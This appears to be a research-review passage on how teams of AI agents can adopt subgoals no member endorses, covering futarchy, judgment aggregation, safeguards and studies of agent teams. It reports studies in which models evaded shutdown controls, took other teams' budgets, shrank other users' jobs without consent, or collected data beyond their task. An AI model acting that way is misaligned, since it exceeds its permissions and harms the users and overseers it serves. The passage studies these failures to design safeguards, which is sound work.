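Lacy and Niou find that voting on the questions one after another, or letting voters trade votes, prevents the last of these failures. If the town votes on the bridge first, residents know the result before they vote on the ferry.

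### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government designed to separate ends from beliefs about how to achieve them. People vote on a measure of welfare that reflects what they want, and betting markets are used to estimate which policies would raise it. For each proposed policy, bettors in one market bet on what the measure will be if the policy goes ahead, and bettors in another bet on what it will be if the policy doesn't. The policy goes ahead if the bets in the first market imply a higher value than those in the second. The organizers cancel the bets in the market whose condition isn't met.

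The earlier results on averaging suggest how this could lead to a policy that nobody wants. Suppose a town must decide whether to attract more visitors and whether to build a car park. It votes on the first question, and a market estimates how the car park would change the yearly number of visitors.

| | Wants more visitors? | Expected effect of the car park | Wants the car park? |
|---|---|---|---|
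| Resident 1 | Yes | −1,000 visitors | No |
| Resident 2 | Yes | −1,000 visitors | No |
| Resident 3 | No | +5,000 visitors | No |
| Town | Yes, 2 to 1 | +1,000 visitors | Yes |

Residents 1 and 2 think the car park would spoil the town square and put visitors off. Resident 3 thinks it would draw crowds, and wants a quiet town. If the market settles on their average estimate, the town builds a car park that all three oppose. Majority votes on both questions would prevent this, because two of the three think the car park wouldn't attract visitors. In a market, one person with an extreme estimate can outweigh two with moderate ones, and a trader with more money can have even more influence.

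A supporter of futarchy could answer that the residents should learn from the market, because traders lose money when they bet badly and so have a reason to be well informed. If Residents 1 and 2 came to trust the market's estimate of 1,000 extra visitors, they would want the car park. Everyone continues to oppose it only if these two still trust their own estimates over the market's.

Two well-known trials used the betting half of the proposal without the vote on values. Since late 2023, MetaDAO, an organization run by holders of a cryptocurrency token, has decided whether to adopt measures by comparing what traders would pay for the token if a measure passed and if it failed. In 2025 Optimism, a blockchain project, had forecasters use play money to predict which applications would attract the most deposits if they received a grant. MetaDAO's fixed end was the token's price, and Optimism's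 was growth in deposits.

Neither trial can show that most or all participants rejected the measure, because a bet shows what a trader expects to happen, not whether the trader wants it. A trial could show this by having participants vote on the end first and asking each of them privately, before the market opened and again after it closed, whether they wanted the measure.

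## AI systems that split goal-setting from planning: formal models and a worked case

In futarchy, voters supply the values and a market supplies the beliefs. In many AI systems, one component similarly sets the objective and another plans how to reach it. Each component, which engineers call an agent, is usually a language model with its own instructions and information about the task.

### How the work is divided

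Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, survey these systems and describe even a single agent as a chain of modules. A reasoning module interprets the situation, and a planning module P turns a goal g into a series of actions:

plan = P(g, r, c),

where r is the result of the reasoning and c is relevant information from memory. The agent then picks an action from the plan and carries it out with a tool, such as a web browser. The goal is an input to P, and the output has no place for the answer that the goal isn't worth pursuing. A plan is therefore a conditional judgment, "if we pursue g, we should do this", much like the charity planners' judgment about the loan.

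Larger systems assign planning, execution and verification to separate agents. Qi and colleagues warn that one agent's error, such as an invented fact or a misrouted message, can spread through the team until its source is hard to find. A subgoal that no agent endorses could be even harder to trace, because it can arise when every agent does its job correctly.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real business with divided roles. A version of the company's Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices, where it researched products, set prices and made sales. A second agent, acting as chief executive, set targets such as selling 100 items in a week and told the shopkeeper that all financial decisions needed its approval. A third agent designed custom merchandise. The shopkeeper could not make payments itself, so it had to check with a human before buying anything.

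In this shop, the agent that set the targets also decided on spending, so it could weigh a purchase against its purpose. The arrangement would be riskier with a separate approver that checked only whether each sum fell within the budget. The goal-setter, the planner and the approver would each have approved its own part, but none would have checked whether the purchase was worth making for that end.

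Other systems avoid the problem because their agents vote on conclusions. According to the *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most systems that solve problems through debate settle on an answer by majority vote, a judge or consensus. If each agent proposes a complete solution, at least one agent has considered the whole question. The danger arises when agents answer different parts of a question and a program combines their answers.

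### A request for 200 processors

Suppose a weather company uses three AI components to run its forecasting service. A goal component chooses objectives, a planner lists what each objective requires, and an executor obtains whatever an approved objective requires. The table shows the message each component writes.

| Component | Instruction | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Goal component | Choose an objective for the next quarter | "Approved objective: extend forecasts from 7 days to 14." |
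| Planner | List what the approved objective requires | "Requirement: 200 more processors." |
| Executor | Obtain what approved objectives require | "Please supply 200 processors for the 14-day forecasts." |

Each component has followed its instruction. Now suppose we ask each of them about both premises and then about the request as a whole.

| Component | Should we extend the forecasts? | Would that need 200 more processors? | Should we get the processors for this? |
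|---|---|---|---|
| Goal component | Yes | No | No |
| Planner | No | Yes | No |
| Executor | Yes | No | No |
| System, following its specialists | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The goal component answers no to the full question because long forecasts are limited by too few observations over the oceans, which processors can't fix. The planner answers no because few customers look beyond a week, so the company should improve its short forecasts instead. The executor supports the objective but answers no because its usage logs show that many of the existing processors sit idle at night. The system sends the request even though all three components reject it.

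If all three had voted on both premises, the objective would have passed two to one and the requirement would have failed by the same margin. The request goes out because the planner alone decides what the objective requires, as in Dietrich and List's theorem on specialists.

The messages also leave out information that could have stopped the request. The planner judged what the company would need *if* it extended its forecasts, but its message lists the requirement without that condition. Neither specialist could record a doubt about the other's question. Adding a space for doubts would be easy, but it would change nothing unless the executor's rule took them into account.

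### Changing the case

Suppose the company adds an orchestrator, a component that reads both records before the executor acts. The orchestrator doesn't help if it checks only that the requirement belongs to an approved objective. It then represents both premises, since it uses both records to choose the next step, but it accepts neither. Similarly, an accountant can match an invoice to an order with no opinion on whether the firm needs the goods.

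*Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello 2017) uses a logic that can express part of this difference because it has two kinds of "and" instead of the usual one. Under the looser kind, a group accepts "a and b" if some members support a and some, possibly different, members support b. The stricter kind requires the same members to support both. The weather company's two premises satisfy only the looser "and", so an executor whose rule used the stricter one wouldn't send the request.

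An orchestrator that judges the premises for itself can change the result. If it answers yes to both, one member endorses the request and three oppose it, which is the milder case where only a majority refuses. If it answers no to either, the outcome depends on whether it has the authority to stop the request. The orchestrator might instead adopt each specialist's answer because the specialist knows more. It would then accept both premises and endorse the request, which would meet Dietrich and List's condition that one member defers to the experts.

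Now suppose all the components are copies of one model. If they also had the same instructions and information, they would tend to give the same answers, so a model that answered yes to the objective in one role and yes to the requirement in another would usually answer yes to both in either role. Copies can still disagree if, for instance, one has read customers' requests and another has read engineering reports. In that case, no member endorses the request if we count each copy as a member. If we instead count the model as the only member, its answers depend on what it has just read.

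Giving the model all the documents and no role is one way to find out what it would answer overall. That answer may also predict what the copies would decide if they talked. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) finds that the majority view in a group of agents usually matches the answer the underlying model gives directly. In Anthropic's shop, the chief executive and the shopkeeper were copies of the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Every agent accepted that bad idea, which is the opposite of the weather company's problem.

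Finally, suppose the executor is a short program that follows instructions and has no answers. The goal component and the planner still refuse the processors, as in Nehring's two-person example. But if each is agnostic about the other's question, no component refuses or endorses the processors. This may be the most common case in practice, since a planner built to take its goals as given doesn't need to judge them.

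### Group intentions before language models

Computer scientists studied how software agents could adopt goals together well before language models could do so. In *Group Intentions are Social Choice with Commitment* (2010), Boella, Pigozzi and colleagues proposed using judgment aggregation for this. Many multi-agent systems attributed a goal to a group only if all or most of its members had it. Boella and colleagues instead required the members to agree that the goal was the group's. Marija Slavkovik, a co-author, set out the model in detail in the 2012 thesis *Judgment Aggregation for Multiagent Systems*.

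In the thesis, three robots decide whether to clean a meeting room. They have agreed to clean it if nobody is in it and either the floor is dirty or the bin is full. Once the group has decided to clean, one robot sprays cleaning fluid as its part in the work, though it may have other goals of its own.

If the robots vote by majority on the three conditions, they can't adopt a goal that none of them endorses, because their rule is what Nehring would call simple. But Slavkovik notes that for some combinations of answers, an aggregation rule can lead a group to a goal that no agent endorses. The remedy is a rule that respects unanimity at least on the goal. The one Slavkovik rates highest takes the answers in order of majority size, largest first, and adopts each unless it contradicts those already adopted. Unanimous answers come first, so no other answer can overrule them. Under this rule,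 Pettit's employees would adopt their unanimous refusal, then two of the three premises, and a tie-break would determine which premise they rejected.

The weather company couldn't use this rule without changing its procedure. Slavkovik assumes that every agent answers every question and that all answers count equally. The company collects only one answer from each specialist, so its records contain no unanimous refusal to which the rule could apply.

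The model also includes three policies for when a group should reconsider an intention. Under *blind* commitment, the group keeps an intention until it has achieved it. Under *single-minded* commitment, it also drops the intention if the goal becomes impossible. Under *open-minded* commitment, it reconsiders whenever new information contradicts one of the reasons it accepted. Suppose a trial shows that extra processors wouldn't improve the 14-day forecasts. A company with either of the first two policies would keep trying to get the processors, because getting them is still possible. Only a company with open-minded commitment would reconsider. It could work out a new decision from the answers it already had, ask again only the agents whose answers the trial contradicted, or ask everyone again. Each option requires more communication than the one before.

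### Testing whether a component endorses a subgoal

Slavkovik distinguishes believing a statement from accepting it. Beliefs depend on evidence and come in degrees, while an agent can choose to accept a statement because its goals or situation call for it. In the model, every agent accepts that the group has made its decision, regardless of how that agent answered about the goal. The wording of a test matters because all the weather company's components could truthfully answer yes to "Have we decided to get the processors?" and no to "Should we get them?"

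A tester could copy the planner's state just after it wrote its message and question the copy, so the questions wouldn't disturb the working system. The tester would ask about the objective, the requirement and the processors separately, without revealing the other components' answers. The instructions should also say that the planner may reject the objective. Otherwise it might answer yes to the full question only because it treats every objective as settled.

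One answer isn't enough, because a language model's answer can change when the question is reworded or repeated. The tester could ask twenty times, half with "Should we get the processors?" and half with "Should we do without the processors?" Support for getting them in 19 of the 20 trials would be good evidence of a settled view, but support in 11 would not. A component that answers yes to both wordings may just tend to answer yes regardless of the question.

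The tester could then check whether the component's answers match its behavior. Suppose the copy can cancel the request without failing at its assigned task. If it endorses the request, it should let the request stand at first, but cancel it if the tester says that the company has dropped the objective or gives convincing evidence that the processors wouldn't help. A component that never cancels is probably just passing the request along. If it cancels before the tester changes anything, it doesn't endorse the request, whatever it answered earlier.

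Finding both premises in the model's internal activity wouldn't be enough to show that the model accepts them, because it would also have to represent a premise in order to reject it. Better evidence would be whether the premises affect the model's own conclusions and choices.

### When several agents behave like one

Interventions of this kind are also central to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026). The paper addresses the worry that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a larger agent with goals that none of them has. It counts as an agent anything that responds rationally to some measure of utility. In the main version of the theory, this means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility, given how the rest of the system works. Any behavior maximizes a constant utility, so a *non-trivial* agent must also change its behavior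 in some circumstances.

To test whether a group forms one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed model that contains all the members with a simpler model that may have a single decision-maker in their place. They specify how to translate outcomes and interventions from the detailed model into the simpler one. The simpler model is a valid *abstraction* if it predicts correctly both when nobody interferes and after every intervention that the translation covers. For example, suppose we change the members' incentives, see what the group does and translate the result. We must get the same answer if we instead translate the new incentives and work out what the single agent would do. In a *strong* abstraction, every intervention on the simpler model must also correspond to an intervention on the detailed one.

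#### The actor and the critic

The first example is a common design in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. An *actor* chooses actions, and a *critic* predicts the reward that each action will bring. The actor is trained to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward, and the critic is trained to predict accurately. Neither is trained to maximize the reward itself.

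Suppose the chance of a reward is 90% in a good state and 20% in a bad one. Action A leads to the good state 30% of the time and action B 80% of the time. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for A and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for B, so the actor chooses B. If we change the environment so that A leads to the good state 90% of the time, the critic's prediction for A rises to 0.83 and the actor switches to A. An agent that wanted rewards would choose the same actions.

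Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for every setting of the probabilities, so the actor and critic together are a single agent whose goal is the reward. This agent has an incentive to influence the state because the state affects its reward. That explains why the system as a whole seems to have such an incentive even though, by a standard test on causal diagrams, neither the actor nor the critic has one.

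Neither part has the goal that best describes the pair, but this isn't a case of a subgoal that no member accepts. The actor always takes the action it scores highest, so it accepts what the system does.

#### Shared goals and fixed parts

Whether a group acts as one agent depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want. In another of the paper's examples, two agents with the same goal each choose 0 or 1. Both receive a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. They can get stuck at 0, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, so it isn't a valid model of the pair. It becomes valid if each agent assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt.

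By Proposition 16, a group can't form a non-trivial agent if the parts that make up its combined decision have fixed policies. This holds when the simpler model is a strong abstraction and its translation preserves every detail of the information on which the combined decision directly depends. A part has a fixed policy if its way of turning inputs into outputs stays the same however the rest of the system changes, even if its outputs vary with its inputs.

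Ruling out collective agency does not prevent unendorsed subgoals. Suppose the weather company's goal component, planner and executor all have fixed policies. Proposition 16 may then rule out treating their combined decision as that of a non-trivial agent, but they will still send a request that all three answer no to. A safety check that looked only for collective agency would not detect that request.

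#### Five countries voting on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point but suffered from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a publicity campaign might, and tested whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent.

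They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate citizens' preferences into a single set of preferences for each country, and tested it on 500 more. The baseline always predicts that pollution will stay at its level from before the change. The table shows the average errors, summed over the five countries.

| Voting method | Error when each country is one agent | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
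|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method uses payments to give citizens a reason to vote honestly, and picks the level with the highest total utility for their country. That total has the same mathematical form as one citizen's utility, so each country behaves exactly like a single agent, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. Under median voting, a country isn't guaranteed to behave like a single agent, but the single-agent model still predicts the results well.

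Under the third method, a citizen drawn at random decides for the country. The result is poor because the neural network can't predict who will be drawn. If the dictator were known, the country would have that citizen's preferences and would fit the model perfectly.

The simulation has no bearing on unendorsed subgoals because the citizens vote directly on a level of pollution, rather than voting separately on an end and on how to achieve it. Under the median vote, the result is a middle citizen's favorite level or a level between the two middle citizens' favorites. The citizens also have different preferences but the same beliefs about what pollution does.

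The method could still help to describe the weather company. If the company's requests changed with the goal component's objectives and the planner's estimates, an observer might predict them by imagining a single agent with those objectives and estimates. That agent would endorse the processors, although no actual component does. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to groups of language models but don't test it on any.

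### Safeguards and their costs

The weather company could prevent the request by putting the full question to a final vote, letting one component judge the end and the means together, or setting a fixed limit on what the system may acquire. The table compares a majority vote, a joint judge that must approve every request, and a limit that blocks any request that would take the month's total above 50 processors.

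| Situation | Final vote | Joint judge | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request for 200 that every component refuses | Blocks it | Blocks it unless the judge accepts both premises | Blocks it |
| A request for 40 that every component refuses | Blocks it | Blocks it unless the judge accepts both premises | Allows it |
| A harmful request for 200 that every component endorses | Allows it | Allows it if the judge makes the same mistake | Blocks it |
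| A useful request for 200 that every component endorses | Allows it | Allows it if the judge agrees | Blocks it |

The main drawback of a final vote is that each component needs all the evidence to cast an informed vote on the full question. Suppose three components each have 20,000 words of evidence about their own question. Having each component read everything would raise the total reading from 60,000 words to 180,000. With ten components, it would rise from 200,000 to 2 million. The components could exchange summaries instead, but the summaries might omit important facts. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, discussion led groups to the wrong judgment in 19.2% of cases that the underlying model could judge correctly with all the facts.

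Letting the components discuss the question before voting creates further problems. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents revise their answers as they read one another's, so an apparent agreement may not last. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds risks acting on a coincidental agreement, while waiting for a stable answer uses more computing. Collecting each component's vote before it sees the others' is probably better. *L-MAD* (2026), an evaluation of debates between language models on legal questions, notes that independent voting exposes disagreement that a forced consensus would hide.

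A final vote also gives the planner a say in objectives it may know little about. Like a straw vote, it can show that the company shouldn't send the request and still leave open which premise to give up.

A joint judge, a single component that assesses both premises, needs only one extra reading of the evidence. If requests can go out only when the judge accepts both premises, every request has at least one endorser. But the judge can be wrong about both, and it may have less relevant knowledge than the specialists. Letting it block requests but not start them would keep the specialists' knowledge in use, since each request would still need their approval.

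The company could go further and let one component do all the work. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that could show how much performance would be lost, which is the team's performance divided by the best that a single agent can achieve with the same amount of computation. If the ratio is 1 or less, the team has gained nothing from dividing the work, perhaps because coordination takes too much effort or each agent sees too little of the problem. The company could then merge the roles without losing performance. If the ratio were 1.25, merging them would reduce performance by a fifth.

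A joint judge that is a copy of the other components may add little. In Anthropic's shop, the AI chief executive rejected more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to give customers lenient financial terms but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

A fixed limit built into the payment system works even when every component makes the same mistake, because it doesn't depend on their judgments. The components can't vote it down, as they could if it were a third premise. But it blocks large purchases that everyone rightly endorses and allows small ones that nobody endorses. It also has to apply to the total over time, or the system could obtain 200 processors in four requests for 50. Someone must choose the limit and handle exceptions.

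Anthropic's shop had the strictest version, since the shopkeeper couldn't make any payment itself and a person had to spend time on every purchase. To save some of that time, a company could let small requests through, put larger ones to a vote, and send only the largest to a person. It would then have to accept some small purchases that none of its components would have chosen.

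## Experiments with teams of AI agents

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a team of AI agents can adopt a subgoal that all of them refuse. A direct test would ask each agent in private about the end, the means-end belief and the subgoal itself, then compare those answers with what the team does. *DiscernBench* (2026), which tests agents in institutional settings, calls for similar evaluations that follow agents' intermediate judgments into the final decision. Existing experiments provide only indirect evidence.

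The nearest experiment compares private decisions with public ones. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, gave four copies of a model the same case, such as a hiring or compliance decision, and each copy privately chose to proceed, block or send the case for review. The copies then read scripted comments that hinted at what the group favored, and chose again in public. Across nine models, between 10% and 47% of the 480 cases went from at least three correct answers in private to at most one in public. When the agents could see one another's private decisions, they recovered between 62% and 100% of the lost correct answers, depending on the model.

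So a group of agents can publicly support something that most of them rejected in private. But these agents changed their own answers to the full question. In the vote by Pettit's employees, nobody changes an answer, and the unwanted result comes entirely from how the chairperson combines the answers. The experiment didn't ask about ends and means-end beliefs separately, so it can't show whether combining separate answers would have had the same effect.

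### Why teams do worse than single agents

Two recent studies found that teams of agents often do worse than one agent with the same job. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), either a single agent or a team of one project manager and eight coders wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else was discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

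In a second task, the agents built a program that recommended 50 news articles and had to weigh page views against misinformation. All members of a team ran on the same Claude model. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the teams' safety scores and a single agent's.

| Model | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
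| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Teams that wrote consulting proposals also scored lower on ethics than a single consultant when they ran on Opus 4.1, but the gap was smaller for most other models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. On average, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did, but only 4 points more after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviors. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a run in which an agent finds and fixes a fault will usually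 score better whatever caused the fault. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

Diffusion of responsibility is a different problem from combining judgments on premises. A coder who sees that the program is missing patients and says nothing has judged the whole result and failed to act on that judgment. The weather company's components each do their own job properly, but the system still requests processors that all of them refuse. The sepsis team also had no disagreement about ends to combine, because the researchers set both goals, and the manager divided the work into pieces of software rather than into questions.

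The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Its success doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because a safety lead of this kind is much like a joint judge, which would also stop most unendorsed subgoals. Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system. That last failure is consistent with diffusion of responsibility, since each of the eight coders could still easily leave the work to the other seven.

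The other study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), tested agents with different ends. Each agent served a different person, and the agents shared a scarce resource. The study compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody. The table gives results for two of the five models, as percentages of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
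|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Queue for releasing software | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes of failure varied. In the computing task, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents did something in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Among the personal assistants, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but about half the time the agent ordered before the request had entered its context. When the researchers blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

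None of this involves a rule that derives a subgoal from separate answers. The GPT and Qwen agents came closest to resource-seeking when they shut down or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. But an individual agent chose to do this each time, so at least one agent accepted it as a means.

The opposite error occurred in the clinic. In some scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived over several calls, often to different agents. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed such a patient, one agent had all the facts by the end, but no agent booked the appointment. An agent that has all the premises therefore doesn't always draw the conclusion. Clearer instructions about when to book and how to use what other callers said raised the team's success rate to 95%.

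### Votes, debate and conformity

Many researchers have compared ways of combining agents' answers, but they nearly always combine answers to the whole question. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 46% of systems take a majority vote on the final answer and 21% wait for consensus. Other systems ask one agent to merge the answers. For example, *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses an agent instructed to form "one final conclusion". Comparing these conclusion-based procedures can show which gives better answers, but not what would happen if the group voted on its premises.

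Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that voting accounts for most of the benefit of debate. Across seven sets of questions, one copy of a small Qwen model averaged 72% correct. Five copies reached 77% by majority vote without discussion, and 74% at best when they debated first. With a small Llama model, one copy averaged 62%, while five copies reached 72% by voting alone and 70% at best with debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also finds little benefit from debate for weaker models.

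Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model in which each agent counts the answers it has seen and becomes more confident in the common ones. They prove that, in this model, an agent's expected confidence in the right answer stays the same from one round to the next. But if all the agents see the same answers, their counts become more alike, so debating a premise would bring them into agreement without making them more accurate on average. By the earlier calculations, this should make it rarer for a group to adopt something all its members reject, and more common for all of them to endorse a mistake. Agents that respond to arguments as well as to how common each answer is might behave differently.

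The best procedure may also depend on the kind of premise. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, found that consensus worked better on questions of knowledge, while voting or a judge worked better on questions of logic. The models were older ones from the Llama 3 family, so the ranking may have changed. If it still holds, a team could require consensus on factual means-end beliefs, which would also give it the benefit of a high quota. But the quota protects the team only if the agents really agree, and they may just be conforming.

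*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested conformity with questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which neither the question nor the answer mentions. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Some peers stated only the answer, such as "Rome". Others gave a wrong first step ("Italy") that led to it, or the right first step followed by a wrong capital. The table shows how often each model switched to its peers' answer.

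| Model | Wrong answer only | Wrong first step | Right first step, wrong second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 49% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 52% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 97% | 8% |

In three of the four models, a false first step was more persuasive than a false answer alone. An agent that misreports an early premise could therefore do more damage than one that only argues for a bad conclusion.

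The researchers also looked for the unstated first step in the models' internal activity. When the models' earlier answers were hidden from them, all four still represented their original first step after switching, at a level well above that of an unrelated control. A model can represent a premise without accepting it, so this doesn't prove that the models secretly disagreed, but it does mean that agreement on a conclusion is poor evidence of agreement on the premises. Hiding the earlier answer also raised Qwen3.5-4B's switching rate from 8% to 89%, so small details of a test can greatly change its result.

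Discussion probably affects disagreements about facts more than those about ends. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), groups of five agents discussed 12 topics from citizens' assemblies in 1,980 runs. Their discussions scored as well as people's on quality of process, but made only small gains on an index of shared reasoning, which measures whether participants who agree on the considerations also agree on what to do. Those gains came mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. After discussion, a team of agents might therefore agree on what a plan requires but still disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

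Discussion can also make agents accept means they would have refused alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that groups of three models were more willing than single models to violate a moral norm for a greater benefit. If a team adopted a harmful subgoal after such a discussion, its members might all endorse it, and an experimenter who questioned them only at the end would miss their original refusal.

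### How often single models seek resources

A team might acquire a resource only because its underlying model tends to do so. Measurements of single models provide a baseline for this tendency, which a team must exceed to show a group effect.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models office tasks with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. One shortcut was to take credits from another team's budget, and another was to run a job under an account with a higher quota. Others involved evading shutdown or maintenance controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models did so about 17% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did.

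Blocking the approved procedure, so that only a shortcut would work, raised the number of runs in which models took one from 4 to 37 out of 210. When the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that the models took it partly because it served their task, as an instrumental subgoal does. Stressing how much was at stake made no difference.

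*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer for 2,800 tasks. After corrections based on human review, the models showed some form of power-seeking in 0% to 5.6% of their tasks. Scores for acquiring resources averaged 0.9% before correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, partly because it wrongly assumed that it should start on later tasks.

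Studies with looser definitions report higher rates. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found that ten agents collected data outside the scope of their task in 7% to 52% of cases. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), most of the eleven models sometimes chose tools with more access than they needed, and did so more often after a failure.

Even one model's rate can change during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested successive versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think on 76 prompts about evading shutdown, deception and similar behavior. The share of answers that expressed such reasoning rose from 25% to 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. These were written answers rather than actions, and two judging models disagreed on almost a third of them.

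Baselines range from 0% to 52%, so researchers running a team experiment need to measure the baseline for their own model on their own task. A model that rarely takes resources when acting alone would be the best choice, because its own inclinations would then be a less likely explanation for a purchase by the team.

### A direct test

Suppose three agents decide whether their team should rent more computing capacity. They vote on three premises: a project is worth doing, it needs the capacity, and the cost is acceptable. The team rents if all three pass. Each agent reads its own set of documents and judges each premise in private. A fresh copy of the agent, given the same documents, judges whether the team should rent, so that the answers about the premises don't influence this one. Both can answer "no view", so that having no opinion isn't counted as a rejection.

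Researchers should choose the premises and the documents given to the agents before seeing any answers. If they told each agent to reject a different premise, every agent would reject the subgoal every time, and the experiment would show only that the software counts votes correctly.

Each procedure's decision follows from the agents' answers by simple arithmetic. The earlier calculations suggest that three agents would adopt a subgoal they all refuse in at most a few proposals per hundred. The experiment measures how often real agents' answers fall into the pattern that produces this result, and whether a working team then rents the capacity.

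The main measure is how many subgoals the team adopts even though every agent refuses them. The table lists the comparisons needed to interpret this number.

| Comparison | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Votes on the premises, or on the full question | The agents wanted the capacity anyway |
| Every agent answers every premise, or each decides one | Dividing the roles causes the result |
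| The team, or one agent with all the documents | The model would rent the capacity however the team was organized |
| Capacity that the project needs, or capacity that is useless to it | The agents want capacity for its own sake |
| Private answers before discussion, or after it | The agents are conforming |
| A team in which any agent can cancel the purchase, or one in which none can | The agents leave objections to one another |

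If the single agent with all the documents also rents the capacity, the team's decision may be a sensible one that its members rejected because they lacked information. If the single agent refuses, the team's decision to rent is hard to explain by either the model's general tendencies or the members' missing information.

The last comparison distinguishes aggregation from diffusion of responsibility. In one team, the agents learn what the team is about to buy and can cancel it. If the agents that refused in private cancel the purchase, then the rule for combining answers caused the purchase in the other team. If they let it through, they are failing to act on their own judgment, like the sepsis coders.

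How documents are distributed among agents can also affect what a team does. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B, with a number in each agent's prompt. When all nine saw the same number, they tended to act alike. Of 24 groups, 17 sent every request to A and the rest sent almost none, and no group finished all eight jobs. When the nine numbers differed, the total sent to A barely changed, but nine groups finished every job. Average answers can therefore hide the patterns that determine what a group does, so the test should compare agents that share documents with agents that don't, and report the answers for each team.

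Unreliable answers could also create false cases. If two agents refuse a purchase and the third endorses it but mistakenly answers "no" one time in ten, a tenth of such purchases will look like unanimous refusals. Repeating and rewording the questions, as in the endorsement tests for single components, would reduce this error. The test also needs enough proposals for a null result to be informative. If a team adopted 300 independent proposals and its agents had unanimously refused none of them, the true rate of unanimous refusal among adopted proposals would probably be below 1%.
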